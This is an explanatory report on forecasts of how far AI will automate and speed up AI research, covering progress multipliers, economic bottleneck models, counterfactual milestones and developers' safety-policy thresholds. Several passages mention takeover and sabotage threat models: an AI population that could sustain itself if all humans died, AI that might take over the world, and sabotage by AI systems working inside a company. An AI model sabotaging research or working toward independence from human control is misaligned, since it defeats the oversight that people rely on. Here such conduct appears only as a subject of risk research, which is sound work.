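METR and FRI also asked about four extreme events, which they chose as signs that society was changing very rapidly or becoming unstable. The events included global energy consumption doubling within a year, as it might in an explosive economic boom, and halving within a year, as it might in a collapse. They also included disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

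Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The estimates rose by similar proportions but by very different numbers of percentage points. For instance, if both groups had doubled their estimates, a forecast of 18% would have become 36%, and one of 0.4% would have become 0.8%. Agreement about the pace of AI progress would therefore leave most of the disagreement about its effects unresolved.

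The participants' reasons suggest that they were partly imagining different events. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, and expected AGI to cause massive changes in energy consumption. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether the acceleration implied AGI, and doubted that even AGI would cause an energy shock or a COVID-level disaster. They pointed to technical and physical barriers and expected people to intervene.

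Doubling world energy use in one year would require new power supplies, and machines to use them, on a scale that no economy has approached. The growth forecast for data centres is small by comparison. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert expected the world's hyperscale data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. The superforecasters' figure was 86. World energy use runs at very roughly 20,000 gigawatts, so the extra 56 that the experts expected over six years would add well under 1%.

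Those figures are for the expected course of events, though, and the pilot's question was about an extraordinary one. An expert who thinks AGI could soon direct robots to build factories and power stations has a reason not to rely on them, but still has to explain how the construction could happen within a year. Energy use, like GDP, is an imperfect sign of how much AI has changed society.

### Could anyone settle the question?

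Because the question measures progress acceleration, a company could in principle satisfy it just by spending more on compute. In the example with *g* equal to 8, algorithms that kept doubling in efficiency every year would contribute a factor of 4 over two years. Training compute would have to supply the remaining factor of 65,536, growing 256-fold a year instead of fourfold. Spending enough to achieve that is hardly realistic, and both groups doubted that physical compute would accelerate significantly.

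A mixture of causes is more plausible. Human researchers could find much better training methods while their employers paid for larger runs, and together these might produce the nine doublings a year. Developers can also speed up progress for a while by moving compute to a newer kind of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the faster growth of METR's time horizon, predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. Requiring growth to last two years excludes some brief jumps, but not a long one caused by people.

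METR associated a threefold acceleration with AI's help because the existing pace already required investment that might be unsustainable. A much faster pace might therefore indicate that AI was making research far more productive. This inference is reasonable, but someone would still have to check whether AI was the cause, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026.

The lack of a real panel is a more serious obstacle. Nobody is responsible for convening the experts or deciding what happens if they disagree. Without a verdict, nobody can score the forecasts, and a superforecaster's record on questions with clear answers is weaker evidence of accuracy on a question that may never have one. METR also found signs that some participants interpreted the concepts differently, despite the effort put into the wording. Some of the gap between 20% and 8% may therefore reflect different readings of the question.

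A published index such as ECI could replace the panel. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) discusses the yearly pace of progress "as measured in effective compute or something like ECI", which suggests that either measure would work. If each doubling of effective compute added the same number of ECI points, a threefold acceleration would mean gaining points three times as fast, but that relationship is an assumption. The baseline would also have to start later than 2018, because models from that year would fail almost everything on today's benchmarks. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. This fits the forecasters' view that post-training was most likely to speed up, but it does not establish a threefold acceleration in effective compute.

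## AI 2027's coder and researcher milestones and the progress multiplier

The threefold-acceleration question did not specify what kind of AI would produce the acceleration. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) instead described four kinds of AI system first, then estimated how much faster a company with each one could improve its algorithms. Their forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

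### The four milestones

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Speed, copies and cost | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the company's best coder | Finishes tasks in a thirtieth of the time; 5% of the company's compute could run 30 agents for every human researcher | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments | The same | 25 |
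| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, with a lead over the best researcher twice as large as that researcher's lead over the company's median one | The same speed and number of copies | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, with a lead over the best professional twice as large as that professional's lead over the median one | Roughly the same, with no separate figures | 2,000 |

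A lead "twice as large" means twice as many doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), a superintelligent AI researcher's work must be worth 16 times the best researcher's (four doublings). The speed requirement applies to finished tasks, so an AI system that types 30 times as fast as a person may not meet it if it needs several attempts.

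A company reaches a milestone once it is able to run that many agents, whether or not it does. Kokotajlo and Lifland also fixed the human headcount at the level they had projected in 2025, so that a company couldn't reach a milestone by dismissing its researchers. The first definition has another version in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published at the same time, which requires 30 agents for each human research engineer. A company with 1,000 researchers, 400 of them engineers, would need 12,000 agents under that version and 30,000 under the other.

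Kokotajlo and Lifland define the progress multiplier by asking how many weeks of algorithmic progress without AI would equal one week with it. If the answer is five weeks, the multiplier is 5. Neither side of the comparison may use much more compute than before. The side without AI may still generate training data with AI or run experiments on it, but may not use it to plan or carry out the research. Its staff size is a projection of how many people a leading company would have employed if AI had automated nothing. If the comparison used actual staff numbers, laying off half a company's researchers would sharply raise its multiplier, because the remaining people would achieve less without AI.

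### Where the multipliers came from

The superhuman coder's progress multiplier of 5 comes from a list of ways fast, cheap coding would help. A company could put all its chips on its most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times as fast), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute (1.2 to 2) and design richer experiments (1.1 to 1.5). But copies of one AI system might share blind spots (0.8 to 1). Multiplying the low ends gives 1.9, and the high ends give 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave 5.8, and they settled on 5, which they describe as a guess.

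AI 2027 tried three methods of estimating the progress multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher. One of them, a list similar to the one behind the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, gave 417, which AI 2027 considered too high. It acknowledges that this is also a reason to suspect the 5 is too high.

The second method started with researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips, so they have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. From informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would progress 40% as fast. They extrapolated this to 22% with a thirtieth of the compute, which makes the multiplier 30 × 0.22, or about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, and a multiplier closer to 8.) They multiplied this by 3 for 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for every worker being as good as the best, then reduced the result for lack of diversity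 and got 26.

For the third method, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a survey that asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much overall progress would speed up if everyone at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. The average answer was a factor of about 5. They doubled this because software accounts for only about half of progress, multiplied by 2.5 again, and got 24. The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it seems because both figures include the factor of 2.5, which came from a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

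The 250 also depends on those friends' estimate that the best staff exceed the median by a factor of 3.25 in research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). Two such gaps multiply to about 10, which turns 25 into 250. For artificial superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied by another 8, based largely on judgement.

Other forecasters have given lower estimates. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that AI that can fully automate AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median estimate of 8 times.

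The difference matters because the multipliers account for most of the speed in the AI 2027 forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people working without AI and with a fixed supply of chips would typically need four years to get from the first milestone to the second, 19 more to reach the third and 95 more to reach the fourth. At a constant multiplier of 5, those 118 years of work would take almost 24. With multipliers rising to 2,000, the median time for the whole sequence was about one year. These estimates were very uncertain, and the 80% interval for the last step without AI ran from 2.4 years to a million.

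### From labour uplift to overall progress

A progress multiplier of 5 does not make AI progress as a whole five times as fast, because it leaves out the growth in training compute. Suppose software supplied a share *s* of baseline progress, counted in doublings, and larger training runs supplied the rest. If software progress now goes *m* times as fast and training compute keeps growing as before, then:

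overall acceleration = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumes that half of AI progress in 2024 came from algorithms, so *s* = 1/2. A multiplier of 5 then gives an overall acceleration of 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, provided that software progress would have kept its old pace without AI. METR and FRI asked about the same threefold acceleration. Anyone who accepted the multiplier and expected a superhuman coder by early 2027 should therefore have thought a yes answer to their question likely.

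Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. Economists often use a simple formula for such cases, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which here makes the pace of software progress proportional to:

labour^*a* × experiment compute^(1 − *a*)

The exponent *a* is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means labour matters more. If compute stays fixed and labour rises by a factor of *u*, software progress speeds up by a factor of *u*^*a*. To make software progress *m* times as fast, labour must therefore rise by a factor of *m*^(1/*a*).

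With *a* = 1/2, doubling overall progress requires the following:

- If *s* = 1/2, then 2 = 1/2 + *m*/2, so *m* = 3 and the labour uplift must be 3^2 = 9.
- If *s* = 2/3, then 2 = 1/3 + 2*m*/3, so *m* = 2.5 and the labour uplift must be 2.5^2 = 6.25.

After METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the same reasoning to estimate a labour uplift of 4 to 9. She assumed software progress was two to three times as fast, a range that allowed for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it came from AI.

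She then argued that the present uplift must be higher, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and new chips used to offset the growing difficulty. Now the difficulty grows faster while the human workforce grows at about the old rate, so unless compute also grows faster, AI has to make up the difference. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the next one take 10% more research effort. A laboratory that achieves three doublings a year instead of one gets an extra doubling every six months, so after six months it needs 10% more effort than hiring and new chips provide. If labour alone has to supply this and *a* = 1/2, labour must rise by a factor of 1.1^2 = 1.21, which raises the required uplift from 9 to about 11.

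Cotra's own rough figure is 10, which she calls very uncertain. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12. An uplift of 10 is a larger gain than giving each researcher's job to a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The labour uplift needed for a doubling also depends on which kind of progress doubles. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR that some of his colleagues disagree with, calculates an uplift of only 3.5. He uses *a* = 0.55 and doubles the pace of research itself, so *m* is 2 and the uplift is 2^(1/0.55). With the same exponent and *s* = 1/2, doubling overall progress would require an *m* of 3 and an uplift of 3^(1/0.55), or 7.4.

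### The limit set by tasks that AI can't do

In the Cobb-Douglas formula, enough labour can produce any speed, which is unrealistic if AI speeds up only some of the tasks. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 30 times as fast, the project goes only 1.9 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, if the tasks that AI can't speed up take a fraction *f* of the original time, the speedup can't exceed 1/*f*.

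Kokotajlo and Lifland say they have heard critics of large multipliers argue that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't go more than ten times as fast. They answer that this holds only if researchers keep doing the same experiments. AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress without making any experiment quicker, since researchers would learn more from each one. This is a good answer for the superhuman AI researcher, which by definition is as good as the best human at choosing experiments, but a weaker one for the superhuman coder, which only has to be good at coding.

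Some evidence suggests that researchers do change how they work. Kwa points out that if research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, researchers could at most double their code output. Anthropic reports eight times as much code per person. This rules out strictly fixed proportions if the new code is comparable to the old, but AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and researchers may be producing code that is barely useful.

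The limit can also apply to the algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the compute, cutting one part's compute almost to zero makes the whole process only about twice as efficient. They therefore expect AI progress to come in spurts, with fast gains in the parts that AI can improve followed by a slowdown unless it starts to help with the rest.

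### Compute as a tighter limit

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about what would limit an acceleration. Most named the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so a large supply of extra thinking would not speed things up enormously.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 1, their formula is the Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is below 1, each input is of little use without the other, so extra labour soon stops helping. The table gives the results for a laboratory with fixed compute, where labour and compute have equal weight in the formula.

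| σ | Labour uplift needed to make software progress 3 times as fast | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.8 | About 14 | 16 |
| 0.5 | Impossible | 2 |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from past data, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Even if σ is 1, the labour uplift needed to double overall progress depends heavily on *a*. With *s* = 1/2, it is about 6 if *a* is 0.6 and about 16 if *a* is 0.4.

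One of the polls that Kokotajlo and Lifland used shows how weak the evidence for any exponent is. Six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that a tenth of the compute would cut their speed to 60%, which implies an exponent of about 0.2 on compute. They also estimated that ten times the compute would make them 18% faster, which implies an exponent of 0.07, so no single exponent fits both answers.

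Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that compute is important and say that their multipliers allow for it. They note that AI companies pay top researchers very well, and that friends of theirs expected about a sixfold gain from replacing a company's median researchers with its best ones on the same chips. This evidence supports the view that skill is valuable when compute is scarce, but it doesn't support the claim that 30 times as many workers would find enough useful work.

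### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI could greatly speed up research without making it keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can keep increasing the pace, with no growth in human labour or compute. Even AI that automated all of the research would not make the acceleration self-sustaining if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

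They describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%.

- **Algorithms to research effort:** about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.
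- **Capability to algorithms:** about 6.5 on a scale based on the ECI, so that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.
- **Research effort to capability:** almost unknown.

The last elasticity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to increase research effort by about 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling to take no longer than the previous one.

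To compare this threshold with experience, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, this is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, because the staff may have overestimated their uplift and labour is only part of research effort. On these numbers, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

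Small changes in the estimates could reverse this conclusion. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still grew threefold, the first elasticity would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9%.

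Their figures also create a problem for Cotra's calculation. If efficiency and research effort grow at the same rate, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last, instead of 10% more. The required labour uplift in the earlier example would then rise from 9 to 36 in six months, which is three times what Anthropic's staff report, so at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

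Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* infers that if AI could do all the research, the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, because software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown. Cunningham and colleagues' different result is about current AI, so the two don't conflict. However, some of the past improvement came from growing compute for experiments, so comparing it with headcount alone may overstate what researchers achieved. Forethought treats a fixed supply of compute as a separate obstacle.

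Erdil and Barnett, who criticise research automation as a target, doubt that the loop would last. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise their argument, each doubling of research effort yields at most about one doubling of progress, given the need for data and experiments, so any acceleration would fade before software became ten times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves estimate four doublings, but they derived that figure from their guess about how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone, so it is not independent evidence against Erdil and Barnett.

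### What the forecasters corrected

To forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic also needed multipliers for the years before then. They estimated these by interpolating between the current multiplier and the superhuman coder's. In December 2025 they added a note that a bug had made the interpolated values too high. With a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the value halfway should have been 1.87, but their program used 3.06. The bug changed the model's median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months.

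The replacement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, corrects a more basic mistake. The old model did not properly allow for ideas becoming harder to find, so if AI doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would keep growing twice as fast forever. Fixing this and lowering the estimates of how much early AI helps moved the forecast for the superhuman coder about two years later. Including experiment compute, which the old model left out, added about another year, as did projecting slower growth in compute and staff. Changes to other estimates added about one more.

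The new model also predicts a slower median takeoff after the superhuman coder. In the old model, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, once AI has automated all of the research and only research taste is improving, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings still get faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland now call the multiplier "AI R&D uplift", which is easy to confuse with labour uplift. Their first milestone is now an automated coder, which they define by how the company would do if it lost all its human coders.

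## Milestones defined by what would happen if the staff were removed

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three are members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*.

Ajeya Cotra of METR applies a similar thought experiment to all of AI research. Early in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she counted AI research as fully automated if firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its technical progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%, a threshold she calls arbitrary. She gave full automation a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and thought that progress would have practically stopped if a company had fired its technical staff when she was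 writing.

Both definitions are counterfactual, based on what would happen if a company lost its staff or its AI. A laboratory can have an automated coder and still be far from Cotra's full automation. Suppose a laboratory's current pace of progress is 100.

| What the laboratory loses | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| AI for software engineering | 40 |
| All human software engineers | 60 |
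| All technical staff | 10 |

This laboratory has an automated coder because it would rather lose its engineers than its AI. But it would fail Cotra's test, because dismissing all the technical staff would also remove the researchers who choose the experiments and interpret the results, and progress would slow by 90%. It would fail even if the engineers were its only technical staff, because losing them slows progress by 40%.

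Counts of who did what could miss how much a laboratory depends on its staff. AI might write 95% of the laboratory's code and run most of its experiments while the staff make a few decisions a week, yet the work might be useless without those decisions. Counterfactual definitions are based on whether research could continue without people, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about runaway acceleration. They also avoid having to divide credit for work that a person and an AI system did together.

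### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major industry has always stopped production completely. Farms would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without modern machinery, but they would lose 100% without people, because tractors need drivers. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

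She names three milestones that an industry would pass as AI improved:

- **Adequacy:** AI can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** progress would be faster without people, as in chess, where a human partner is now of no use to a computer.

The automated coder milestone is roughly equivalent to parity in software engineering alone. Cotra describes her 25% test as somewhat beyond parity, which holds if losing the AI would slow progress by more than 25%.

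It would be hard to tell when AI had reached adequacy, because no company would test for it by handing its research over to AI that was much worse than its staff. Cotra thinks that today's AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they had to run AI research alone, but she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already passed this milestone. Tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years.

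Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes making chips, building the factories and supplying the power. Her self-sufficient AI population also depends on production. In another Planned Obsolescence post, she defines it as a set of AI systems, with the machines and factories they need, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She chose this target because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would die out too.

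Self-sufficiency depends on both what AI can do and how people use it. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them, the AI might not survive without those people. Cotra considers this dependence on use an advantage of the definition. She expects the AI industry to automate its own production within a couple of years of being able to, so anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about something important. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she says self-sufficiency would come quite late and that weaker versions would probably be more relevant to policy. For example, a forecaster could ask how many people a population of AI systems would need to sustain it, and whether those people would need any expertise or could just follow the AI's instructions.

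### How much the dates depend on the definition

Cotra warns that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives. In early 2026, for example, she expected adequacy in AI research within about two years. Redwood Research reports her median dates for parity as early 2030 for research, about four years away, and mid-2032 for production, more than six years away. She said only that a self-sufficient population was more likely than not within ten years.

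Changing the threshold can affect a forecast much less than changing the industry. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's post, gave parity in AI research a 30% chance by the end of 2028. He gave about 26% to a stricter version in which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. If every laboratory that meets the stricter version has also reached parity, the stricter milestone is also met by then in about 87% of the cases where parity is (26 divided by 30). He evidently expects AI to progress quickly from parity to the stricter milestone.

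Greenblatt also explains why subtracting one median from another exaggerates the wait between two milestones. His medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at almost everything are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects a median wait of only about 1.75 years. Each stage has some chance of taking extremely long, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median back.

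### Counting the work instead

Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), forecasts the automation share using eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa objects that the larger model depends too much on METR's time horizon. One of its parameters, which controls whether the horizon's growth keeps speeding up, could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

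In Kwa's model, the automation share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. If each step along the curve takes a 20-fold increase in effective compute, which is within his range, the share rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and just over 99%. He assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that pace, the five steps would take just under six years. The full model also allows for AI speeding up research, ideas becoming harder to find and compute growing more slowly after 2029.

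It calculates research output with a Cobb-Douglas formula:

(*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

Here *L* is human labour, *f* is the automation share and *C* is compute. People spend all their time on the tasks that AI can't do, so when *f* is 99%, their labour counts for 100 times as much.

However, a laboratory in this model could automate 99% of its research and still fail all of Cotra's tests. It would not even have reached adequacy, because if it dismissed its staff, *L* would be zero and so would its output. It would not have reached parity either, because losing the people would slow research more than losing the AI. If α is 0.2, which is also within Kwa's range, losing the AI would divide output by 100^0.2, or about 2.5, which is a slowdown of 60% rather than 100%.

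This happens because Kwa assumes that AI can't do the remaining 1% of tasks at all. He meant this to be conservative, and real AI might be able to do some of those tasks, though badly. Still, his date of 2032 is not a forecast of when a laboratory could do without its staff. He calls his parameter values educated guesses and doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

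### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's latest dates

The AI Futures Project's newest forecasts focus on a superhuman AI researcher instead of an automated coder. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone shares its name with the one in *AI 2027*, but this definition gives no figures for speed or number of copies.

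| Forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to a new version of METR's time horizon, results from new models and faster estimated growth. Kokotajlo shortened the horizon's assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

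Lifland thought it would need 125 years. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site, he put his own estimates into Kokotajlo's model. Using his doubling time moved the model's date from June to October 2028, and also using his 125-year requirement moved it to December 2029, almost exactly the date from his own model. So four of the 18 months came from disagreement about how fast AI was improving, and the other 14 from disagreement about how capable AI has to be to meet the definition.

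In August the forecasters conceded that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The AI Futures Project therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and expected the amount above 1 to double every five months until the uplift reached 20. That amount would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. An uplift threshold is easier to understand than a time horizon, but choosing 20 still requires a judgement about when a company would prefer AI to its engineers.

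METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues took it to imply that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation from staff-reported uplift gave mid-2028.

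Lifland's median moved about three years, largely because of one report. METR would not have been surprised if progress had sped up by as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times, so the new dates are less certain than the two forecasters' agreement makes them seem. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that much of this change in forecasts should have come months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

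### Who could settle the question

A reader on the AI Futures Project's site objected to the automated coder milestone because no company is going to fire its technical staff to settle a forecast. The reader added that even imagining the choice between giving up the engineers and giving up the AI doesn't help, because a company near the threshold would fall behind its rivals either way. The choice becomes obvious only when the company is well past the threshold, and by then it may already have dismissed the engineers to save money. Someone replying for the forecasters acknowledged these weaknesses but said that all the alternatives they had considered seemed worse.

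Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its engineers. An auditor could check this ratio from the accounts, but spending is a poor measure of dependence. A laboratory's electricity bill may be much smaller than its payroll, yet the laboratory would stop without power. The ratio could also fall as AI became more important, if AI became cheaper at the same time.

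Most practical evidence covers only one side of the comparison, how much a company would lose without AI. Experiments estimate this by taking AI away from some workers. Estimating how much the company would lose without people would require giving AI whole projects and keeping the staff out. Even then, the AI would use ideas and code from human colleagues elsewhere in the company, so the trial would underestimate the loss. A short trial would also underestimate it because training runs already under way would continue for a while after everyone left. Surveying staff about which loss would be worse, as OpenAI has done, is cheaper but gives only their opinion.

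Cotra's definition also doesn't specify which benchmarks count, how long after the dismissals to measure progress, or whether the company may spend the saved salaries on more chips. She imagines human researchers still setting broad goals for thousands of agents, but those researchers would be gone under the test. Anyone applying the test would have to decide whether the remaining managers could set the goals instead.

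The judge would also need access to the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for their report, and Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But companies can still refuse outside evaluators, so a forecast that relies on such a judge needs the company's agreement in advance.

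With that access, a judge could rule out full automation more easily than confirm it. If AI teams repeatedly got stuck within weeks on ordinary research projects after their human colleagues left, the company would clearly still depend on its staff. If the teams succeeded, the judge would still have to find out whether they could choose the next projects, and whether their choices would stay good once they had used up the ideas the staff left them.

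## Acceleration thresholds in the developers' safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that lists dangerous AI abilities and the precautions the company plans to take against them. All three lists include the automation of AI research. A company that promises to take precautions before this happens has to define it first. The wording matters more than in a forecast because it determines when the company has to act.

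### Anthropic's first two levels

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024 for AI that could significantly advance AI development, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It worried that such AI might create new dangers faster than anyone could test for them, and thought that automated AI research might be an early sign that AI would automate research in other fields.

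In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined "dramatic" as two years of growth in one year, at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so the higher level required growth of roughly 1,000-fold in one year (35^2 = 1,225). METR and FRI later used the same 2018–2024 baseline for their threefold question.

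A laboratory could reach the lower level without its research getting much faster if progress depended mainly on chips and the judgement of senior staff. Anthropic associated that level mostly with the risk of sabotage by AI systems working inside the company, which could happen at any pace of research.

Each level required safeguards unless Anthropic could make a positive case that a model was well short of it. That case had become harder to make by November 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4.5. The model came close to the top score on all of the company's tests of AI research, so the tests gave little indication of how far it was from either level.

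### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its earlier promise to stop training AI that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that paused alone could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. This argument is reasonable, but every company in a race can make it, and none of them will pause if they all do.

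The new policy has a single threshold for automated research, and Anthropic has revised its definition twice. Version 3.0 described a doubling of the pace of AI progress as compressing two years of progress into one. After readers pointed out that this needed clarifying, Anthropic published a new definition in version 3.1 in April, saying the change did not significantly affect the substance. The current definition comes from version 3.4, which took effect in July.

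### What the July 2026 definition requires

Models can cross the threshold if Anthropic determines that they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times a competitive cost. This is far more demanding than the 2025 level, which required AI to replace only a junior researcher.

The alternative is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period (at least three model generations) before AI contributed much to research. The pace must also be at least twice what the company would expect today without a significant contribution from AI. It must also be plausible that the automation of research caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

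Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year.

- Effective compute normally grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year.
- At twice the pace, it grows by a factor of 9^2 = 81 a year.
- If training compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three times their old pace (3^3 = 27).

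Using the fastest sustained period as the baseline makes the threshold harder to reach than the old 2018–2024 average did. If progress averaged three doublings a year but reached four during its best three generations, the threshold would now be eight doublings a year instead of six. But AI only has to be a plausible cause of the speedup, which is much easier to show than that AI actually caused it.

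In the July revision, Anthropic decided that a large progress multiplier would not cross the threshold if progress was no faster than before. A slowdown from other causes might keep offsetting AI's contribution, so there would be little reason to expect an explosion. The company says it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

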